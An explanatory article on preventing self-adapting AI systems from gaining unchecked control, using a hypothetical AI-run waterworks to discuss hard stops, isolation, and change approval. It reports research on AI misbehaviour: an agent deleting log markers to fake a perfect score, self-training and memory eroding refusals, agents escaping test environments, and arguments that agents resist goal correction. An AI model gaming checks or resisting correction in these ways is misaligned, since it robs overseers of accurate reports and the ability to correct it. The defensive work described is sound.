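# Keeping a self-adapting AI system from gaining unchecked control: hard stops and separation from critical systems

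## Self-adapting AI, and what losing control of it would mean

A self-adapting artificial intelligence (AI) system can change itself while people are using it. It may alter its numerical parameters, memory, instructions, tools, code, or objective. Most software changes only when its makers change it, so a test result from January is still useful in December. A self-adapting system may have changed so much by then that the result no longer applies. If such a system runs machinery that people depend on, those responsible for it need to know whether it could gain power that nobody can take back, and whether an emergency stop or separation from critical equipment would prevent that.

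Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's parameters as the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it does with an input. Large models have billions of them. During training, an algorithm scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to improve the score. That score is part of the system's objective, which is whatever its makers train it to achieve or its users instruct it to achieve. A model can improve its score without getting better at what its makers intended. The report describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right.

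An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending commands, rather than only answering questions. The harness, which is the ordinary software around a model, turns the model into an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The harness runs a loop in which it assembles a prompt, passes it to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, and adds the result to the next prompt, without needing a person at each step. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness determines, including which tools the model may call and when execution may stop. These two rules matter a good deal for safety, but they are stored in files and code like any other software, so an agent with permission to edit those files can change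 its own limits.

### Fixed, updated and self-adapting systems

A fixed system keeps the parameters and harness it had when it was approved, so people have tested the version that runs. It can still go wrong as the world around it changes. Companies update many systems after release. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers gather feedback and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data without repeating all of its original training. Someone at the company chooses the data and the date of the update, and can test the new version before anyone uses it.

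In a self-adapting system some or all of those choices pass to the system. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, place the difference in who runs the process, since the same training algorithms can serve either arrangement. Their notation is worth having. They write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W})

where Γ is the architecture that connects the parts, ψ stands for the models, C for the context (prompts and memory) and W for the tools. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that takes the present system, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r it received, and returns a new system:

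Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Any of the four components may differ in Π′. As the step repeats, each version results from the behaviour of the previous one. If somebody approves Π₀ and the system updates weekly, the version in use a year later is Π₅₂.

Gao and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving if its changes come from its own experience, last, and alter how it acts, and if it has some way to explore or start learning on its own. They add that full autonomy is still an aspiration and that much existing work falls short of it. A looser test is better for safety purposes. Self-adaptation here means any change that an AI system makes to its own parameters, memory, instructions, tools, code or objective while in use. It includes changes made on a schedule that a person set, because whoever approved the old version faces the same difficulty either way. It also includes the easily overlooked case of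 a system that keeps notes and acts on them later, even if its parameters never change. The worry in all these cases is drift, a gradual change in behaviour away from what people tested and approved.

### Why a pump is different

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote guidance with agencies from five other countries on using AI in OT. The guidance uses "safety" to mean only physical safety, because these systems can harm people and property.

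A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong sentence before anything happens and can ignore it, but a wrong command to a pump takes effect when the pump receives it. A breaker that closes at the wrong moment can put current through a line that someone is repairing. CISA and ASD's ACSC make a similar distinction between AI that recommends and AI that acts. They say operators can put a recommendation through their existing process for approving changes, while trouble with an AI system in direct control can escalate before they know of it. Physical effects are also harder to undo than software changes. An engineer can restore last week's version of a program in minutes, but that doesn't remove water with too much chlorine that has already entered the mains.

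Switching everything off does not always help either. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it does the least harm when nobody is controlling it. A circular saw is safest when off, but shutting off a pump that keeps a town's pipes under pressure creates a hazard.

### An example: the town waterworks

In a hypothetical waterworks that supplies a small town, a dosing pump adds chlorine to the treated water, and larger pumps lift the water to a hilltop tank, from which it runs down to the houses. An AI agent, made of a language model and a harness, operates the plant. It reads the tank level, the flow, the pressure in the mains, the chlorine remaining in the water at several points in town, the weather forecast, the price of electricity and the operators' shift notes. It is allowed to set only the speed of the pumps and the dose of chlorine. Its objective is to keep chlorine and pressure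 within the ranges the utility set, at the lowest cost in power and chemicals.

Every Sunday night the agent retrains itself. The harness collects the week's readings, the commands the agent sent, and the scores that followed. The agent selects the records to learn from, a training program adjusts its parameters, and the new version takes over on Monday morning. The agent also keeps a file of notes from week to week and writes small scripts for routine jobs. At first, nobody at the utility examines the new version before it starts work.

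This is plausible. A competition on AI control of drinking-water chlorination took place at a major AI conference in 2025, and *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) mentions entries ranging from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A competition is still some way from a utility letting AI control its dosing pump, though, and the example here gives AI more control than the agencies advise. CISA and ASD's ACSC want utilities to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is in the loop, and they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. Because the example ignores the first piece of advice, it is a fair test of the other safeguards a utility might use.

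The agent could hurt people in three ways.

The system could add too much chlorine to the water. *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, issued by federal agencies, describes a similar incident from February 2021 involving another chemical. Intruders reached the control software of a town's treatment plant and changed the amount of sodium hydroxide, which is caustic. Staff noticed at once and corrected it.

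A self-adapting AI system that controlled a water utility's pumps could run them until the tank overflows. WaterISAC (2025), the water industry's body for sharing security information, reports that a hacktivist group with links to Russia did this for 30 to 45 minutes at a utility in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024.

It could also let the water pressure fall. After a series of attacks on pump and valve controllers in 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that low pressure can draw groundwater into drinking-water pipes, according to *Escalating Cyber Threats to U.S. Water Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Frantz Ward.

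The agencies attributed all of this to human attackers, but a pump responds the same way to a command from an AI agent. A slow error may also be harder to catch than an attack. Staff noticed the 2021 change immediately, whereas they would have much less to notice if the dose rose slightly after each Sunday's retraining.

### Unchecked control, and how it could come about

Unchecked control is power over people or machinery that no person or independent device can limit, reverse or end. These are separate abilities, so an operator at the waterworks might be able to end the agent's run but not reverse what it did to the water.

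The more common term in the literature is "loss of control", but writers define it differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a system operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noticed this disagreement and proposed three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. A Deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control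 is permanent and causes the most severe harm, up to human extinction. They set the threshold between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control at a national emergency, so the poisoning of one town's water would probably count as a Deviation.

People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving goals, and by that account people can lose some of it to systems far below superhuman ability. If the agent at the waterworks crashed and left the pumps idle, the town would lose control of its water, but the agent wouldn't have gained it. Unchecked control is the narrower and worse case, in which the system is still in control.

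The agent could gain these permissions because people grant them. Suppose it does well for a year, so the utility widens the range of doses it may set, then lets it operate the valves, then stops requiring the operator's confirmation because that slows things down at night. Each of these decisions might be sensible by itself, and the agent need not malfunction at any point. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow their method from safety engineering, stress that a system may reach a dangerous state even when every AI component works exactly as it was trained to. Stix and colleagues would have the utility limit permissions to the minimum the task needs, an old rule of computer security.

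A system can also gain access that nobody meant to give it, for example by finding a password in a maintenance script or a route from its own server to the valve controllers. AI agents got past the limits of their test environments in this general way in 2026, most famously in the break-in at the software company Hugging Face. Gained access is not always clearly separate from granted permission. Stix and colleagues expect that very advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions, and a permission that an operator gives under manipulation looks like any other in the log.

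The utility could also lose control by becoming dependent on the agent. It may keep both the legal right to switch the agent off and the switch itself, but not dare to use either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that finds intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. Its proposed test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". At the waterworks, ordinary retirements could be enough to fail that test. If the two operators who know how to run the plant by hand retire and the utility does not replace them, it can no longer stop the agent without stopping the water. Bengio and colleagues call the society-wide form of this dependence passive loss of control.

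Self-adaptation makes each of these worse. The utility gave permissions to the original system, Π₀, but the retrained system, Π₅₂, now holds them. An agent that writes its own scripts may open a path that did not exist when an engineer last checked. After a year of retraining, the pump settings may follow a logic that no operator has learned, which makes it harder to take over by hand. The analytical tools lag behind somewhat. Barrett and colleagues leave systems that modify their own training process to future work.

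Bengio and colleagues report that experts differ widely on how likely the severe cases are. Some find them implausible, while others consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for these cases: the system must have the capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A waterworks decides most of the third condition but has little say over the first two, which depend largely on the company that built the model.

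### Three answers, and the work they imply

Safety engineers tend to think that a hard stop (a way to halt a system without its cooperation) and separation from critical machinery can, within limits, keep a self-adapting system from gaining unchecked control. They argue that if independent barriers limit what any controller can do to the plant, it matters much less what the controller is or has become. CISA and ASD's ACSC lean this way in their guidance, which calls for failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. Critics reply that no single switch can stop AI systems that run on many machines in many places, that isolation doesn't last because people keep opening useful connections, and that a switch can itself be attacked. The Indian Express (2026) collected several of these objections when a federal kill-switch bill had stalled in the United States and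 California's governor had just told a panel of experts to consider such a switch. A third group, mostly theorists, holds that a stop works against a capable system only if its makers built the system to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting them or seeking to cause them. These groups disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different systems in mind, and a barrier that contains a pump controller may not contain a system that can find flaws in the barrier.

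Whoever has to make the waterworks safe, or judge whether it is safe enough, has several jobs to do, roughly in the following order. They first need to find out what the agent can change about itself, then approve each change and keep a way to undo it. Next, they need to separate the agent from the critical networks, keep the older mechanical and software protections beside the machinery, and judge whether the isolation would hold against a more capable system. They then need to design the stop, check whether the agent has reasons to resist it, and settle who may order it and how many copies of the agent it can reach. Finally, they need to rehearse both the stop and running the plant without the agent.

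## Find out what the system can change about itself

It is more useful for the utility to ask its vendor what the waterworks agent can write that it, or a later version of it, will read or run again than to ask whether the agent learns. If asked about learning, the vendor will probably describe only the Sunday retraining. The agent also edits its notes and writes scripts during the week, and both can change how it runs the pumps on Tuesday. The full list may include anything from a text file to the design of the next version. Items closer to the design are harder to inspect, but they aren't always more dangerous.

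### Notes, instructions and tools

Stored memory is the shallowest part of itself that a system can change. The harness saves a record of what the agent did and how it turned out, the model condenses the record into a lesson, and the harness puts the lesson into the prompt for a later task. The model's parameters stay the same, but its output changes because its input is different. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how SE-Agent, a coding agent, distils strategies from its past attempts at programming problems and uses them on new ones.

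An agent's standing instructions are also text in the prompt, but developers write them as orders. Some agents can rewrite their own instructions. In Hyperagents, a research system, a part called the meta agent reviews how the working part did on a set of tasks and writes new directives into the working part's instructions. The system then runs the tasks again. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that a few rounds of this were enough to change how the working part wrote code, for better or worse.

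Self-written tools go a step further because they run as code. When the agent has no tool for a job, it writes a short program and saves it. The harness adds the program to the list of tools the model may call, so the model can reuse it in later work. Live-SWE-Agent, which fixes software faults, builds tools like this in the middle of a job, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A saved tool still relies on the assumptions it was written with, even after they stop being true. If the waterworks agent writes a script that averages four chlorine sensors and one of them later sticks, the script will go on averaging all four.

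### Harness code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can edit its harness can change its own limits. The idea has an old theoretical form. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts. Such proofs are out of reach for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent and repeats a loop:

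1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that scored well and have few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The program tests the new version on 10 problems, and on more if it does well.
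5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

A new version doesn't have to beat its parent to be kept. Two of the versions that led to the best agent on one benchmark scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses faults from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and never benefited from them, and its gains tapered off early. That is decent evidence that the self-modification itself contributed to the improvement. The changes were mundane ones that let the agent view part of a file, replace one string instead of overwriting the file, and make several attempts and have a model choose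 the best. They also helped with a model that was not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The researchers froze the parameters of the underlying models, kept the archive and the choice of parents out of the agents' control, and ran everything in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with time limits.

### Weights: SEAL

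Engineers often call a model's parameters its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a language model writes the material for its own retraining. The model receives some new information C and writes a "self-edit" SE, which consists of training examples and sometimes settings for the training run. If C is a passage of text, SE might be a list of statements that follow from it. An ordinary fine-tuning program then changes the parameters θ:

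θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a program adjusts a model to reproduce the examples more closely. The updated model is then tested on the task, and the result becomes a reward r for the self-edit. A second training process uses these rewards to make the model better at writing self-edits, so the model learns which data to write as well as learning from that data.

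*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code. SEAL restricts self-edits to data and settings and keeps the update step fixed. The waterworks has roughly the same arrangement, in which the agent chooses the week's records and a training program it cannot edit does the rest. An engineer can read the records to see what changed on Sunday night, but nobody can read the new parameters that way, so someone has to test how the new version behaves.

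### The score and the next version

An agent can change the score it optimises without changing the formula used to calculate it. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) divides the learning loop into three parts, which pick the tasks, judge the results and write the update, and counts a system as self-evolving if it supplies at least one of them itself. In Absolute-Zero, a training method for language models, the model picks the tasks by setting itself programming exercises, and it earns a reward for exercises that are useful to learn from. It then tries to solve them, and an ordinary program checks the answers.

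Other systems judge their own results. When there is no answer key, they sample several answers and treat the most common one as correct. If a model usually makes the same mistake, this method rewards the mistake. Jiang wants evaluators to keep the test tasks outside the agent's control, since an agent that chooses its own tasks could raise its score by choosing easier ones. The waterworks agent could similarly raise its score by choosing records from quiet nights.

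The most fundamental thing a system can change is the procedure that produces its successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves much of this procedure to its human designers. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains that Hyperagents and another research system, Gödel Agent, make the procedure itself editable. Gödel Agent does this by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. A milder form is already in commercial use. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a substantial part of its own later versions, though people review the code.

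### How behaviour that nobody asked for arises

A self-modifying system sometimes raises its score without fixing the problem the score is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues used their machine to work on a known fault in which a model writes out an imaginary tool call, with imaginary results, instead of calling the tool. The harness put a marker in the log at every real call. A model that wrote out an imaginary call tended to copy the marker too, so the scoring program looked for those copies. After two modifications, one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers from the logging code, against its instructions. The model still made imaginary tool calls, but it had no markers to copy, so the scoring program could not detect them.

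The agent cheated this way even though the researchers had hidden the scoring functions from it, and they found this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide them. Nobody had listed the score as something the agent could change, but the agent could edit the logging code, and the score depended on the log.

Self-generated training data can also weaken earlier safety training. Shao and colleagues, who call this kind of harmful drift "misevolution", tested four Absolute-Zero models before and after self-training. All four became less safe on every benchmark used to test them. The smallest general-purpose model's share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. The coding models did worse, and the smaller one went from refusing 31.3% of requests to write malicious software to refusing 0.6%. These models weren't very safe to begin with, so the results may not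 carry over to a carefully trained commercial model.

But the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual when the researchers tested two of the models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. They suspect that developers add safety training late and that it is shallow, so any further training can erode it. A short round of extra safety training brought the smallest general-purpose model back to 62.75%, still below where it started.

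SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, retrains itself on tasks built around its recent failures. Shao and colleagues, who did not build SEAgent, measured how this affected its safety. On RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks, the agent completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before self-training and 55.3% after, according to a rule-based check. The change varied by type of task. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHA tests (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), and stayed at zero on social media. In one case, a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but the retrained one did it.

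Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model, to improve an agent's results on ordinary coding exercises. The resulting workflow made three attempts and chose the best, which looks harmless by itself. But with this workflow, the agent refused only 5.6% of requests for malicious software, down from 36.3%. The selection step tended to pick the most complete answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful of the three.

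Tools can cause a similar problem. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents that wrote a tool for the first task and reused it for the second behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. With Claude 4 Sonnet, more than half of the unsafe cases involved a sound tool that the agent applied wrongly. Agents that collected tools from the internet did worse. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects to make 371 samples, and the best of six models rejected only 7.28% of them. When told to check for danger first, that model rejected 69.0%.

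Suppose the agent at the waterworks writes a script that averages chlorine readings over an hour to remove noise. A month later, retraining shifts the agent towards short, strong doses that save on chemicals. An engineer could reasonably approve either change on its own, but with both in place, the hourly average hides the peaks in chlorine.

### Drift without any change to the weights

Turning off the Sunday retraining would not stop drift. Shao and colleagues let SE-Agent build up memory over three rounds of ordinary software problems and then asked it to write malicious code. Its parameters had not changed, but its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This is one of the more worrying results in the study, because the model was large and had refused almost every such request at first. Adding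 a line to the prompt saying that the memories were only references and that the agent should decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, the researchers tested an agent with 10 questions after every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began offering refunds to get good ratings. With only 10 questions per test, exactly how its safety changed over time is uncertain, but this behaviour, recorded in the logs, is a plausible cause of the collapse. A utility that watches only for slow trends could miss a change like this, because its agent could write a bad rule into its notes after a single unusual night.

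Agents can drift from their goals even without a permanent memory, because a long task fills the prompt with earlier events. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All the agents tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt and under adversarial pressure, but some models kept to their goals far better than others. They also found signs that agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites a related test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, and even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over very long runs.

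*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives much more exact figures, such as a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. Those figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of real agents, so a utility shouldn't set its inspection schedule by them. The paper's list of things to watch is more useful, and includes how often an agent uses each tool and how often people have to correct it.

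### Faults that later versions inherit

A self-adapting system can keep a fault long after the cause is gone. Roesner and Kohno tested this on three coding agents that improve themselves over generations, using benchmarks altered to simulate tampering by an attacker. Two of the agents, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), picked up a security flaw within five generations. The evolved agents then put the flaw into 30 out of 30 answers to ordinary programming tasks that gave no reason for it. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark put it into 0 out of 30.

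The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to affect. It picked up the flaw only after the researchers altered one of its internal prompts, and then with only one of the three models they tried. The original prompt's request for general improvements, rather than fixes for particular tasks, seems to have protected it.

SICA has a committee of three AI judges that reviews every proposed change. The judges objected to complexity and missing tests but let the flaw through. When the researchers put contaminated agents back on a clean benchmark for several more generations, the flaw stayed in 28 out of 30 answers from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and in all 30 from SICA. The clean benchmark neither rewarded nor penalised the flaw. A benchmark designed to penalise it brought the altered Darwin Gödel Machine down to 8 out of 30. At the waterworks, a faulty sensor could have the same effect as an attacker,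 because a week of false readings could shape the agent for months after somebody replaces the sensor. The utility therefore needs a way to go back to an earlier version as well as a way to approve new ones.

All of these results come from laboratory tasks. Shao and colleagues call for larger tests in realistic settings, and Zhang and colleagues never put their evolved agents to real use. Roesner and Kohno mention Claude Code, which is in real use, only to show that such systems exist, and they do not measure its drift. Most of the safety tests also count how often an agent obeys harmful requests, such as writing malicious software, which a pump controller is unlikely to receive. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the waterworks agent would go wrong. But the results do show that ordinary self-improvement, with no bad intent from anyone, can remove behaviour that developers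 had trained in, and that changes to any of several parts of the system can cause this.

### Will it rewrite its own objective?

People often worry that a self-adapting system will decide to pursue something else. The best-known theoretical argument points the other way. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI agents will try to protect their goals from modification. Suppose an agent has a utility function u, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and always acts to get as much u as it can expect. Write V_u(p) for the amount of u it expects from following a plan p, and p_u for the plan that is best by the standard of u. If the agent adopted a different function u′, it would afterwards follow p_u′. But p_u is already the best plan by the standard of u, so

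V_u(p_u′) ≤ V_u(p_u)

The agent can't gain from the switch by its present standard, and it may lose. Hibbard (2011) proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. But such an agent would protect a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one, and might resist people who tried to correct it.

The inequality depends on the agent using its present utility function to judge the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In their model each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have next. They distinguish agents by how they value the future:

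- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and allows for the fact that a changed version of itself would act differently. It has no reason to make a harmful change.
- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It would adopt one that gives the top score to everything. At the waterworks, that would mean replacing the chlorine and pressure targets with a rule that always returns 100.
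- An ignorant agent plans as if it could not change itself. It may damage its own goals by accident because it does not foresee what a modification will do.

None of these describes the waterworks agent very well. On Sunday night a training program adjusts its parameters to raise its score on the week's records. Nothing checks whether the new version will serve the old objective, so Omohundro's argument does not apply. It does not apply to the customer-service agent either, which turned to refunds because a high rating went into its memory, not because it weighed up its goals. An agent can act to preserve its goal only if it has a stable goal, foresees the effect of a change and has some say over whether the change happens. Present self-training systems mostly lack that foresight and control, and it is debatable whether they have stable goals.

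There is good evidence, at least from the laboratory, that these systems can end up doing something other than what their makers intended. The claim that they will deliberately redefine their objectives is too strong. More capable systems might come closer to the agent that Omohundro had in mind. The utility would then have less reason to worry about drift and more to worry about resistance, including whether the agent still accepts being shut down after each change.

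In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent that has only one policy available to switch to is an ordinary fixed agent. An engineer usually can't restrict an adaptive system that much, but can find out how many changes it could make to itself.

### An inventory for the waterworks

The engineer should start with what the agent's account on the server can write to, because the manual lists only what the designers intended the agent to change. This is easy to test by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change each file.

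| Part | What the agent can do to it | When a change takes effect | What the engineer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Add, edit and delete freely | At the next prompt | Rules drawn from a single event; old notes that no longer hold |
| Standing instructions | Nothing, by design | At the next prompt | Whether the agent's account can write to the file anyway |
| Scripts | Write, save and rerun | At once | Which scripts handle sensor readings or send commands, and what they assume |
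| Harness code | Nothing, by design | When the harness restarts | Write access to the code, the logs and the limits on dose and pump speed |
| Parameters | Choose the records for retraining | Monday morning | Behaviour on a fixed set of test situations |
| Score | Influence it through the choice of records and the scripts that prepare readings | At the Sunday retraining | Which sensors feed the score, and whether the agent's scripts handle the data first |
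| Next version | Shape it through the training records | Monday morning | Whether the training program, its settings and its schedule are out of the agent's reach |

The utility would be most likely to overlook the agent's ability to affect its own score. For example, the agent might have written a script that discards chlorine readings far from the average because it assumes they are sensor errors. If the scoring program uses the cleaned readings, a dangerous peak disappears from the score as well as from the screen, and the next retraining rewards the settings that caused it. The utility can easily prevent this by having the scoring program take its readings directly from the sensors, through code that the agent can't edit.

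The engineer should also follow each script to whatever it calls. A script that can start other programs may give the agent write access that the agent's own account lacks, and the agent may write such a script on any weekday. The inventory is therefore accurate only for the day it was made, and the utility has to repeat it whenever it approves a new script or a new version.

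## Approve each change and be able to reverse it

For each part of the waterworks agent, the utility can forbid the agent from making changes, allow them within fixed bounds, or allow them after review. It should forbid the agent from changing anything used to evaluate or limit it, which means the harness code, the standing instructions, the scoring program and the training program. People can still change those parts, and the agent can request changes, but its account should not have write access to the files.

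Fixed bounds suit small, frequent changes that would take too long to review one by one. For example, the harness could limit the notes file to two pages and delete each note after 30 days unless an operator renews it. The agent may still write a bad note, but it won't last long. Each new script or set of parameters needs its own review.

A model can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, so forbidding every change would be simpler but would leave that loss uncorrected. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC use "model drift" to mean the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model's new data no longer resemble its training data. If the town connects a new well whose water uses up chlorine faster, an agent that cannot change will keep dosing for the old water. The agencies therefore tell operators to update and validate their models regularly.

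### From proposal to takeover

The utility could handle the Sunday retraining like this:

1. The training program works on a copy of the agent and produces a candidate version. The version that runs the plant stays as it is.
2. A separate computer tests the candidate in a simulation of the plant. The agent can neither edit nor read the tests.
3. An engineer who had no part in producing the candidate looks at the results and at what has changed, then signs the version or rejects it.
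4. The candidate runs beside the old version for a week without authority. It receives the same readings, but its commands go to a file and not to the pumps.
5. The candidate takes over. The old version stays on the server, complete with its notes and scripts, ready to run.

Software engineers call the week without authority "shadow mode". It works well for catching a candidate that crashes or gives wildly different commands, but all the readings that week result from the old version's commands. If the candidate would have halved the dose at two in the morning, the file shows the command but not how much chlorine would have been left at the far end of town by noon. Only a simulation or a cautious live trial can show that. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on test equipment, then moving to realistic systems with real controllers attached, and only then to the live plant. The simulation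 should also include a heatwave, a burst main and a stuck sensor, because the trial week may include none of them.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful candidate will pass the tests. If the tests wrongly pass 5% of harmful candidates and the training program can keep submitting candidates until one passes, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful candidates gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. When a candidate fails, somebody should find out why before another run starts.

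### Keep the tests, the key and the log out of reach

A system that can edit the evidence about itself can fake good results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it got a perfect score by deleting markers from its own log. Protecting the files may not be enough, because in the attack that Roesner and Kohno studied, the attacker controlled only the benchmark and had no write access to the agent. The utility therefore needs to control who can add tests as well as who can edit them.

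Even secret tests become less useful with repeated use. Each pass or fail reveals a little about them, and if the utility uses the results to tune the retraining, the agent will gradually fit those particular tests. An easy remedy is to reserve some tests and run them only a few times a year.

A program computes a short fingerprint of all the files in the version, and the engineer signs it digitally with a private key. Before the server loads a version, it checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered even one character of a script, the fingerprint no longer matches and the server refuses to load the version. This protection fails if the agent's account can read the private key, replace the public key or edit the checking program. To prevent that, the engineer could carry the private key on a small device, and the check could run under an account that the agent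 cannot use. Notes change too often to be signed, so the signature doesn't cover them and they have their own limits. A valid signature proves only that the engineer approved these exact files, which may still be unsafe.

The log should go to another machine that accepts new entries but no edits, because an engineer tracing a bad dose has to know which version of the AI ordered it. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines.

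### Precedents in medicine and industry

Medical regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

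- The *Description of Modifications* lists the planned changes and states whether software or people will make them.
- The *Modification Protocol* covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it against criteria set in advance, and release the update.
- The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

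A similar plan for the waterworks might permit weekly retraining on sensor records, provided that chlorine stays in range in every simulated test and that no dose in those tests differs by more than 5% from the dose the first approved version would give. If the utility instead compared each version only with the one before, a dose that rose by 1% a week would pass every time and be 68% higher after a year. A plan like this works for retraining because the utility knows in advance what sort of change to expect, but it works badly for scripts because nobody can list months ahead what the agent will write.

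For the period after approval, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. They also advise setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI. At the waterworks, the rule could be to restore the old version if chlorine at any sampling point stays out of range for 15 minutes, and to switch to conventional automation if the old version does no better. The waterworks should set these numbers before the new version starts, because a manager pleased with the savings may otherwise find reasons to delay going back.

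### Anthropic's 14-day wait

AI companies face a larger form of the problem when they use a new model to help build the next one. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he argued that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. He would also like a legal waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

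Some evidence supported the concern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter techtrenches.dev, gives these figures and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

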